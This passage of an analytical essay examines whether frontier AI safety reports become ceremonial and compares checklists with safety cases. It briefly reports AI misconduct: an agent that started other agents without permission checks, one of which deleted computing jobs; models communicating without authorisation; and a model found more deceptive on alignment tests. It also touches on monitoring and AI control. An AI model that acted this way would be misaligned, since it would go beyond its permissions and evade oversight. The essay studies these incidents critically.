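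Hair and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 published papers in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single checklist item. Only a few companies publish detailed safety reports, so nobody can run a trial like theirs on finished reports. But the same safety teams write report after report, so they can learn from criticism quickly, whereas a scientist may see a journal's checklist once every year or two. With so few developers, a small team of critics like Goldacre's could also check every major safety report in a year.

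It would have little to check them against, though. Goldacre and colleagues could find switched outcomes because researchers had to publish a dated plan before the trial. AI developers publish general thresholds, but they have no public registry for stating which test results would lead them to a given conclusion about a particular model. If the government institutes in STREAM's model answer released the conditions they had received before testing, anyone could quickly compare those conditions with the report. Much of the underlying data would stay private, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether the company had run the tests properly or left out a test with embarrassing results.

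A public commitment can apparently hold even when someone stands to lose money. Companies supported nearly all of the later heart trials, and those trials still reported that most of the treatments hadn't worked. Commercial pressure is therefore a less decisive difference between drug trials and AI evaluations than it seems. But a government institute funded the heart trials and often helped to run them, so the company that made the drug wasn't the sole judge of its success. An AI developer usually designs the test, runs it, interprets the score and sells the model.

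The gaming experiment applies to AI developers more directly than any of the medical studies, because these companies have the best tools for writing plausible justifications. Anyone who uses an AI model to score safety reports against a checklist should therefore have it compare the answers with test logs or other records, not only with the developer's prose.

Surgical teams use their checklist while they can still stop the operation. A company could similarly have the heads of its testing, security and product teams answer a few questions aloud before they approve a release. An observer could record how often these meetings led to a repeated test or a delay. The Ontario study is a reason not to rely on companies' own figures for how often they hold such meetings.

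## When documentation becomes ceremonial

Documentation is ceremonial if it satisfies a requirement but affects neither the analysis nor the decision. A developer could publish a 200-page report that meets every criterion of a reporting standard, even though it would have run the same tests and released the same model on the same day without writing the report. Staff in Ontario's hospitals may have treated the surgical checklist in a similar way, ticking the boxes without making the checks.

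### Where the idea comes from

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt procedures because society expects them. A company, school or hospital with the expected departments and methods gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not those methods improve its work. These methods also make it look responsible and help it avoid accusations of negligence. Meyer and Rowan called such procedures "myths" because people take their value for granted without checking, though some may work.

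The expected procedures can also get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by decoupling, in which the official structure satisfies outsiders while staff do the job in their own way. Managers then inspect and evaluate less, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". The COMPare project found a clear case of decoupling in medicine, where a journal was listed as endorsing CONSORT but its editors denied ever having required authors to comply with it.

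The accounting scholar Michael Power extended this kind of argument to auditing in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit. Audits under the Illinois law could follow the same pattern, since the auditor must assess a developer's internal controls but doesn't have to judge whether the developer is right about the risk.

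*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't follow its written policies. In means–ends decoupling, it follows them, but this does little to achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become more common and more important, because outsiders were now pressing organisations to follow their own policies.

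Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended the text to clarify that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. This was a small policy–practice gap, since the original text had apparently described more testing than anyone had done.

Anthropic's staff survey on automated research is a better example of means–ends decoupling. Anthropic did run the survey and rely on it, but, as METR concluded, the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and honesty about the procedure could not have fixed that.

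Reporting standards and laws are much more useful for catching gaps between policy and practice than for catching tests that weren't worth running. An official can compare a developer's promise with what happened, and a scorer can check whether the developer described its test, but neither has to judge the test's value.

Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, but this is weak evidence of perpetual reform, because a company whose models change this fast would also have good reasons to keep revising its policy.

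### Other ways a report can fail

People sometimes call any disappointing report a box-ticking exercise. The invented model Heron shows how the faults differ.

| Fault | What happened with Heron's report |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | The test score decided the release, but the developer left out the number of questions |
| Mistaken | The developer took a low score on a textbook quiz as proof of safety and released Heron because of it |
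| Deceptive | The developer knew that Heron had beaten the experts and hid this |
| Unread | The developer based its decision on the report, but nobody outside the company opened it |
| Ceremonial | The developer had already settled the release, then commissioned a full and accurate report that nobody used |

A ceremonial report can be true in every detail, because a company usually has little reason to lie in a document that it doesn't expect anyone to act on. An unread report may still have served its purpose inside the company.

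A developer can fix an incomplete report by adding detail, but a ceremonial report needs a different remedy because more detail only makes it longer.

### Three tests for ceremony

Three questions help to identify a ceremonial report:

- Sensitivity: would the text have differed if the results had been different?
- Timing: did the developer write it before making the decision?
- Track record: has any report of this kind ever changed a decision?

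The sensitivity test has to apply to the conclusion and the reasons for it, because a printed score changes with the result even when nobody has thought about what it means. Claude Mythos 5.1's virology score had little effect on the release, so the system card's passage on it was close to ceremonial, although other passages weren't.

Changes to the thresholds make them harder to meet. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. On the same evidence, Anthropic might have concluded that they met the old one.

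There may be good reasons for the new wording. Mowshowitz considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario, though he worries about looking only at that one. He also says he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions. If he is right on both points, the thresholds don't explain why those decisions were sensible.

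Outsiders can apply the sensitivity test over time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has standing sections on how the new results change the analysis in the latest risk report. A reader could collect these sections from successive cards and count how often they report a change. Inside the company, a manager could give one writer the real results and another an altered set, then compare the conclusions they draft.

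The timing test is simple for anyone who can see the drafts, but the publication date is a poor guide because a team may have argued over an internal version weeks before the launch and published a tidied copy later. The test also suits model reports better than risk reports, which come out periodically and aren't tied to a single release.

A short run of launches that went ahead unchanged is weak evidence that safety reports are ceremonial. If a sound review process would stop or change one launch in ten, there is still a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that 12 in a row would go ahead unchanged. For 30 in a row, the chance falls to about 4%, and suspicion would be more reasonable. A changed decision counts in a report's favor only if the report helped to cause it. SecureBio's interim report on GPT-6.2 Astra meets this test, because OpenAI supplied a safer variant after receiving it, but that report was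 private and written for people who could still act on it.

#### Hard cases

Suppose Heron's developer copies last year's report after the launch and changes only the model's name and the scores. The report fails on sensitivity and timing. But the copied text mentions that the questions came from a textbook chapter, and a virologist complains that the chapter has nothing to do with making a virus. The developer replaces the test before its next launch. The report was ceremonial for the people who wrote it, but it changed a later decision because a competent reader could learn from it where the questions came from.

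A report can become ceremonial without being boilerplate. METR used survey answers disclosed in one Anthropic document to criticise the summary in another, and that disclosure was useful regardless of how much its writer had thought about it. Asking which decision a report is supposed to inform is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole document is ceremonial.

Conversely, approval can be a ceremony even when the analysis is real. Heron's safety team might write a careful report before the launch, with conclusions that depend closely on the results, but a chief executive who has already promised investors a date might release the model without reading the report. Better writing wouldn't help, and an outsider who had only the report would probably think well of it.

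### Whether frontier reports are drifting towards ceremony

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how developers reacted to documentation requirements in a workshop at a start-up. The company makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. The researchers had condensed parts of the EU's AI Act into 14 requirements on subjects such as technical documentation, data and human oversight. Small groups described what they already did about each requirement, suggested ways to meet it, and helped rank the suggestions by effort and impact.

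The developers welcomed requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw that they already met some others in practice. They viewed requirements meant mainly for verification as box-ticking. The company also held an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, but this had not by itself made the development team aware of what the law required of a particular product. This resembles the gap Meyer and Rowan described between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work.

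The study covers one small company whose products fall outside the law's high-risk categories. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, so colleagues may have softened their criticism. Leading developers also employ safety testing specialists, who may feel differently. The study is therefore better evidence of how documentation becomes ceremonial than of how often it does. People treat a requirement superficially when they can't see whom it helps, and many reporting criteria help only distant readers.

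#### The resignation of OpenAI's lead report writer

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging whether a model is too risky to release. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected to OpenAI releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

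Few people are better placed than Robinson to know whether OpenAI's reports mattered, but his published complaint is mostly about something else. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the two changes he called urgent. He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and new science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching. Neither change concerns the reports, and in the passages that newspapers quoted, he doesn't call the reports empty or say that managers ignored them.

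His account fits means–ends decoupling, since OpenAI kept publishing long safety reports while the person in charge of them thought the company wasn't being careful enough. It fits equally well with the possibility that the reports were useful but couldn't make up for a rushed schedule.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. On 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The cancellation is strong evidence that OpenAI's tests can change a decision, but weaker evidence about its reports, because a bad result can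 stop a launch before anyone writes a public report.

#### Late, missing and unresponsive reports

When Reed and colleagues chose reports to score in 2025, some companies had published nothing on their best model. Launching a model without a report suggests that the company didn't need the public document to make its decision. The same is true of a late report, unless the company had an internal version in time. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report by the time of release, so a punctual report is now weaker evidence that anyone inside the company used it.

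Mowshowitz noticed a subtler sign in Anthropic's August risk report. He writes that Anthropic concedes a version of his objection at several points but doesn't change its conclusion. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly, and later accepts that many other claims would fail if this were wrong. A concession needn't change a conclusion if the author has already allowed for it. But a report full of admitted doubts that never change anything would fail the sensitivity test, even if it sounded candid.

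This evidence shows rushed launches, flexible thresholds and requirements whose purpose the writers can't always see, all of which can make documentation ceremonial. It doesn't show that reports matter less than they did two years ago. Finding that out would require comparing drafts, results and decisions over time, which nobody has done.

### When an AI writes the report

AI can also make a report ceremonial, even in a well-intentioned company. A long, specific and well-organised report used to be some evidence that people had spent time on the problem. A language model can now produce such a report in minutes, so a reader can no longer infer from the text that anyone thought about the problem.

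Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use "decoupling" for this separation between a text and the human activity that used to produce it. They don't discuss safety reports, but the three functions they identify apply well to them:

- Evidentiary: the text shows something about its writer, as a student's essay shows what the student knows. A careful safety argument suggests a careful team.
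- Formative: writing changes the writer. Requiring judges to give reasons makes them deliberate, and Heron's developer might discover the flaw in its test while trying to justify it.
- Constitutive: the text gets its status from how someone produced it. A statement that the head of safety judges a risk to be low isn't that person's judgment if a model drafted it and nobody considered it.

When AI could have written a report, readers immediately lose evidence that the author reasoned through the argument, even if the author used no AI, because they can't be sure. Writers who stop drafting also lose practice in reasoning, but this takes longer to notice. A safety team that stopped drafting its own arguments might publish excellent reports for a year or two before finding that its newer members had never learned to spot a bad argument.

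While people had to write the reports, one document could give a regulator the facts, show a reviewer signs of care, and, as supporters of checklists hoped, make the writer think harder, so nobody had to decide which function mattered most. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call the breakdown of this arrangement "second-order decoupling" and warn that institutions will tend to repair whatever is easiest to see or matters to the most powerful people. For example, when students use AI to write essays, an oral exam can show what they understand, but it doesn't give them practice in building an argument. Similarly, METR could interview the people responsible for a safety report to find out whether they understand it, but those people would already have missed the chance to learn from writing it.

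For purely factual criteria, such as the number of questions or the model version, an accurate entry is just as good whoever wrote it, and automating these would leave people more time for the rest. This argument is much less persuasive for a falsification condition, which states what result would have changed the company's mind. A model can easily suggest a plausible result, but the answer is true only if someone at the company would have changed their mind because of it.

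#### Automatic model cards

Automated documentation has been unreliable even for facts when they aren't written down. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that writes a model card from a model's code and documents, in under a minute for most models. In NVIDIA's tests, the toolkit completed 91% of the fields, and 76% of those were correct. When NVIDIA deleted the documentation for five of the models, leaving only the code and settings, the toolkit still completed 61% of the fields, but accuracy fell to 28%.

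The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the 76% is a share of completed fields and the 28% is a share of the fields that NVIDIA could verify. With documentation, the toolkit completed 91 of every 100 fields and got 76% of those right, or about 69. Without it, the toolkit completed 61 of every 100. If nearly all the fields were verifiable, about 28 of those 61 were correct and more than half were wrong.

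NVIDIA says the toolkit marks missing information as "not found" instead of guessing, so that people can fill the gaps. That is the right design, but NVIDIA's claim is hard to reconcile with so many errors unless the verifiable fields were unusually difficult ones. The toolkit's main language model is also well behind today's best models, which would probably do better.

If a team never recorded why it chose a test, even a better model can only leave the field blank or invent a reason. A blank is useful to a reviewer, but an invented reason would look as if the team had thought it through, like the false justifications that the AI assistant gave top marks in the NeurIPS experiment.

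### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is the best evidence that frontier reports have not become ceremonial. In it, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody would have seen a warning.

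Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

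Readers can find a weak point in this check because Anthropic published the details. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The attacker's questions would then be among the 378, most of which staff didn't read. If 19 of the 378 (5%) had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in five. Even someone who read one of the attacker's conversations might have mistaken the attacker for a conscientious tester.

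The disclosure changed Anthropic's stated conclusions. In February, with the gap still open, Anthropic had rated the risk as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It now says that the risk in February was low, not very low, and that finding one such gap makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. The February report was mistaken on this point, but Anthropic was evidently willing to revise its rating.

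The gap ended in April, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have discovered it by writing the August report. The report instead made the failure public and tied it to a rating that Anthropic then had to defend or correct. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps in their own systems.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models do serious harm on their own, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The caution is welcome, but the rating no longer follows from the argument printed beside it. Mowshowitz points out that "very low" and "low" have no strict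 definitions, so the choice between them is partly subjective.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, calls these labels the least interesting part of the document and the accounts of incidents the useful part, because they make specific claims that could prove false. One account concerns an AI agent that started other agents without the usual permission checks or monitoring. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Ratings and incident reports can evidently differ a great deal in value within the same 186 pages.

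#### A critical review by Claude

Anthropic also published its own model's review of a draft. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The 24-minute review found the misalignment section largely faithful, but also "more reassuring than the full record supports", partly because a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The review also criticized Anthropic for removing an important incident entirely when it could have published an abstract version, and revealed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk level.

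This AI-written text drew on the company's records and gave readers inconvenient information, which people fear such texts won't do. The disagreement is the kind of fact that STREAM calls for and that outsiders normally can't check. But the review had little effect on the report. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail, and published the report. A review that the company prints but doesn't act on is useful to readers but close to ceremonial for the authors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could also have requested an outside review, but had not done so by the time the report came out.

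#### A sceptic who changed his mind

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his commentary on the policy that introduced them, he called flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and expected the reports to have only some influence on what Anthropic did. After reading the August report, he wrote, "It turns out I was wrong." Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

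He changed his mind about whether the reports are informative, which is a separate question from whether they affect decisions. He found the arguments for low misalignment risk weaker than he had expected, and finished the report slightly less confident that the risk was low and inclined to call it medium. A purely ceremonial report probably would not have moved an attentive reader away from its own conclusion, though he is only one reader and an unusually patient one.

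Anthropic has also changed its practice. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it says it has expanded its monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents based on its frontier models. The summer's security incidents probably prompted this more than the report did. In November it declared that it had met its acceleration threshold, but it is unclear what part its reports and reviewers played in that decision.

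### When a ceremony becomes binding

A report that begins as a ceremony may not remain one. Once a company has publicly said that it does something, its employees, customers and regulators can ask whether it actually does, and stopping becomes awkward. People who join the company later may also believe the promise and start to carry it out.

Anthropic's risk reports show how a voluntary document can become binding within a few months. In October 2025, Anthropic described its pilot report on sabotage as an exercise, partly meant to rehearse a review process for when its policy would require such an argument. By February 2026, in its first risk report under its new policy, Anthropic was promising another every three to six months. That commitment has legal force because California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own policy. Anthropic meant the pilot as preparation for real use,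 so this is not a case of an empty document becoming meaningful.

One company's disclosures can also create expectations for others. OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed its models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but that nobody had escalated it. Rep. Casar's office, in the US Congress, cited this admission in a letter to Anthropic and asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July in the external test environments where Anthropic's models had caused incidents. The office complained that Anthropic's earlier reply hadn't addressed the question.

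The same pressure can push companies to promise less, because a developer can close the gap between its policy and its practice by weakening the policy instead of doing more. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI argues that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This kind of honesty closes the gap, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless the remaining commitments are worth keeping.

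Expectations also form most easily around things that outsiders can see. Anyone can notice a missing report or a section dropped since the last one, but it takes an expert to notice a lapse in reasoning. A published falsification condition, which states what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, would be visible to outsiders too. If a developer included one in its report on one model and left it out of the next report, anyone who compared the two could ask why.

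## Formats that require an argument, and how to test whether they help

A developer can meet most of STREAM's criteria without explaining why its test results mean that a model is safe. The safety case, the main alternative to a checklist, consists largely of that explanation. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 and later required them for offshore oil platforms. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, which is a claim about the outcome. It isn't enough for a developer to show that it followed a standard or used the latest tests, which is roughly all that a completed checklist shows.

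### A short safety case for Heron

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. It relies mainly on two types of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into smaller ones, such as one for each way a model could help a hacker, and works only if the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to check with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, a developer might infer that a model is bad at finding security flaws because it failed a set of test problems, which is reasonable only if those problems resemble the real task. The paper also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

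Heron's developer could use this format to argue that Heron does not give novices dangerous help in biology. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose the developer has replaced its textbook quiz with written questions about laboratory problems. Heron answers 31% of them correctly, compared with 35% for science undergraduates with a search engine.

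| Claim | Support | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Novices fail mainly because they can't solve practical laboratory problems | Virologists' judgment | Heron might help in another way, such as with planning |
| The test brought out Heron's full ability | Testers removed its refusals and gave it tools and time | Someone may find a better way to prompt it |
| Heron knows no more about these problems than novices can find online | Scores of 31% and 35% | The sample of questions may be unrepresentative |
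| Heron would therefore be little help to a novice in a real laboratory (weakest step) | The written test stands in for real work | A novice could work with Heron for months |
| This will still be true at the next assessment | Protected weights and a retest every three months | Someone could steal the model and train it further |

The weakest step treats Heron's score as the score of a novice who uses Heron, and it fails even if the questions match real laboratory problems perfectly. A novice who uses Heron has both Heron's knowledge and their own. If the two get questions right independently of each other, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.69 × 0.65, or 55%, of the questions. The novice won't always know which answer to trust, so the pair would score below 55%, but they could still score well above 35%. An uplift study, which compares novices with and without the model, would test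 this directly.

Real evaluators also use benchmark scores as a proxy for real-world help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) acknowledges doing so, partly because comprehensive uplift studies were lacking. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full complexity of developing a weapon. Scores could overstate or understate the help a model gives. For example, a model that scores very well may be of little use to someone who keeps contaminating their samples.

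A developer of one of today's strongest models could not make Heron's argument. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, scored far above expert virologists, so its developer has to argue that safeguards keep the knowledge away from novices. Clymer and colleagues outline such a case for an imaginary developer. It depends, among other things, on the people who attack the safeguards in tests being more competent than the average novice attacker, and on the safeguards staying in place throughout the deployment. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms for about a year. Anyone who had to show that safeguards stay in place would have had a reason to check every platform, but only if they had thought of contractors as users.

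Doubts also add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of a cybersecurity case in which every part had to hold. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is 0.95. If Heron's developer were 90% sure of each of its five claims, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five were true (0.9⁵). Barrett and colleagues found such percentages hard to justify, but thought that estimating them could improve a safety case. Heron's developer would at least learn that an uplift study would be more useful than another hundred questions.

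### How far safety cases had spread by 2026

In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) began a programme of safety case "sketches", which set out the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need. The institute's *Safety cases at AISI* says that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then, because too many research questions remained open. Institute staff have since worked on a template for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks, a sketch for controlling untrustworthy models, and Clymer and colleagues' misuse example. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes using the sketches to find gaps in the measures for controlling a model, and then building tests for the abilities that could exploit those gaps.

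Developers have adopted the idea more in their policies than in their published documents. By 2024, Google DeepMind's policy listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one of its levels of protection, and Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more dangerous models. Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest published equivalent, since they contain explicit claims that METR could rate one by one.

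Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases cover only the decision to release a finished model. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. They want developers to include earlier choices in the safety case, such as what to leave out of the training data.

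This criticism is fair, but AI developers can't fully copy aviation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Even with a record of careful choices, developers would still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

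### The Nimrod and the problem of arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod MR2 military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the official Nimrod Review (2009) in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

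Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he writes that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. In a later speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that the outsourced work had produced a large amount of paper to the effect that the aircraft was safe, and had missed obvious risks.

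The Nimrod's 30 years without a fatal fire were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even with a 3% chance of such a fire each year, there would be a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of that record. The Nimrod case also shows that a format built around an argument can become as much a formality as any checklist. Writers who already know the conclusion can produce claims, arguments and evidence for it without looking for anything that might change it.

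Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format encourages this. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from around 2011, she says that someone can always argue that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous, and that people trying to prove a system is safe will focus on the evidence that it is. She recommends against certifying systems on the basis of an argument for safety. She also says that the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. That goes further than Haddon-Cave, who wrote that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

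Her concern about bias is harder to answer, and it favours checklists. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list message about an article in that newspaper, Leveson (2014) argues that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because people can't select what they tell the regulator. STREAM's factual criteria have this advantage. Heron's developer has to report how many questions the model refused, even if the number is inconvenient. But the developer still chooses which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

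A regulator who imposes detailed rules is also implicitly arguing that anyone who follows them will be safe, as Wilkinson notes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to Leveson. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that established standards contain accumulated experience and set a solid minimum, but change slowly and may not suit a particular system. That favours rules for aircraft software, where people have learned from decades of failures. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, so a fixed list is more likely to omit something important.

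#### How little evidence there is

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "weak" in *Safety Cases* (2021). The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Controlled comparisons are hard to arrange because few companies would pay to prepare the same system for approval twice. Serious accidents are also too rare for their numbers to be a useful measure.

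Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for the British safety regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how offshore companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. But the review covered perceived benefits, and Wilkinson isn't a neutral judge because he helped the regulator develop the safety case rules. AI companies already employ specialists to think about dangerous abilities, so a requirement to do so would probably help them less. Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, because he found no source for it, but neither of them has evidence that would settle the matter.

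### Making someone argue the other side

The usual reply to Leveson is that a good safety case must include the arguments against it. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the people writing a safety case should also study why the system may be unsafe. Goemans and colleagues include this in their template by attaching defeaters to individual claims. The AI Security Institute also plans for researchers to look for "countercases" and attack the safety measures. The developer then has to show that the attackers were capable and had good reasons to succeed, because a failed attack by someone without the skill or motivation is weak evidence of safety.

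Writing down defeaters doesn't remove the bias, since a writer who wants to release a model can choose doubts that are easy to answer. According to Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, earlier research shows that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Someone other than the writer therefore has to challenge the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend using people from outside the company, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Wilkinson says that British and Australian offshore regulators rely on rigorous challenge for this reason, and he links its success to the quality, status and pay of the regulator's staff.

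METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey suggests that outside challenge can work for AI. METR noticed that the survey's lowest answer was compatible with an employee thinking the chance was 45%, a defeater Anthropic could have listed itself. A safety case would have made METR's review easier by stating the inference from the survey to a very low risk as a separate step.

It may also help to ask teams to estimate how large a risk is instead of asking them to show that a model is safe, because this gives them more freedom to reach an unwelcome answer. Anthropic did raise its own risk ratings in August 2026. For now, the most sensible format is probably a short argument with its weakest step marked, and a factual checklist as an appendix. Readers can see from the argument how the team reached its conclusion, and the checklist makes it harder to leave out inconvenient facts.

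### Smaller changes to a checklist

Developers who don't want to write safety cases could still improve their checklists. Each of these changes addresses a different failure.

| Change | Failure it addresses | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items | Staff spend their time on details | Readers lose facts they need |
| Thresholds published before testing | The developer picks a threshold after seeing the score | The threshold is too high for any model to reach |
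| A mandatory section on disagreements | Managers leave out dissent | Staff avoid dissenting in writing |
| Completion before the release decision | Staff write answers when it is too late to change anything | The people deciding don't read them |
| Random in-depth audits | Nobody competent checks the answers | Auditors can't see the important records |

STREAM's 20 or so factual criteria could go into a standard data file that an assistant or a program fills in, so that the safety team could spend its time on the eight criteria that require justification or commitment. Deleting the factual items instead would be a mistake, because readers use facts such as the number of questions to correct a developer's conclusions.

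Evidence from medicine gives some support for publishing thresholds before testing. Far fewer large heart trials reported success once researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, though other changes probably contributed. For AI, the main benefit may be that critics can object to the thresholds before the developer has a result to defend.

STREAM has a criterion on disagreements, but managers can satisfy it with their own summary. A stronger rule would let dissenters write the section on disagreements themselves, anonymously if they wished. In a small team, colleagues may guess who wrote it, so some people will still keep quiet.

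A company can prove that it finished its checklist before the release decision by publishing a digital fingerprint of the document first and the document itself later. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the document. Publishing it takes almost no effort, though it can't show that the chief executive opened the document. A document that includes the thresholds could be finished before testing and cover both changes.

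Audits are the most expensive change and probably the most useful. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks, so nobody could examine every report that closely, but auditors could select reports at random. If each report had a one-in-four chance of selection, a developer that published eight a year would have a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of at least one audit, and couldn't know in advance which reports to prepare most carefully. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the developer knows when its yearly audit is coming and chooses the auditor.

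### What it would take to evaluate a standard

Nobody knows whether any of these formats makes developers reason better. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report that NIST commissioned and published in January, Lane (2026) finds very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. One reason she gives is that people often treat producing a standard as an end in itself.

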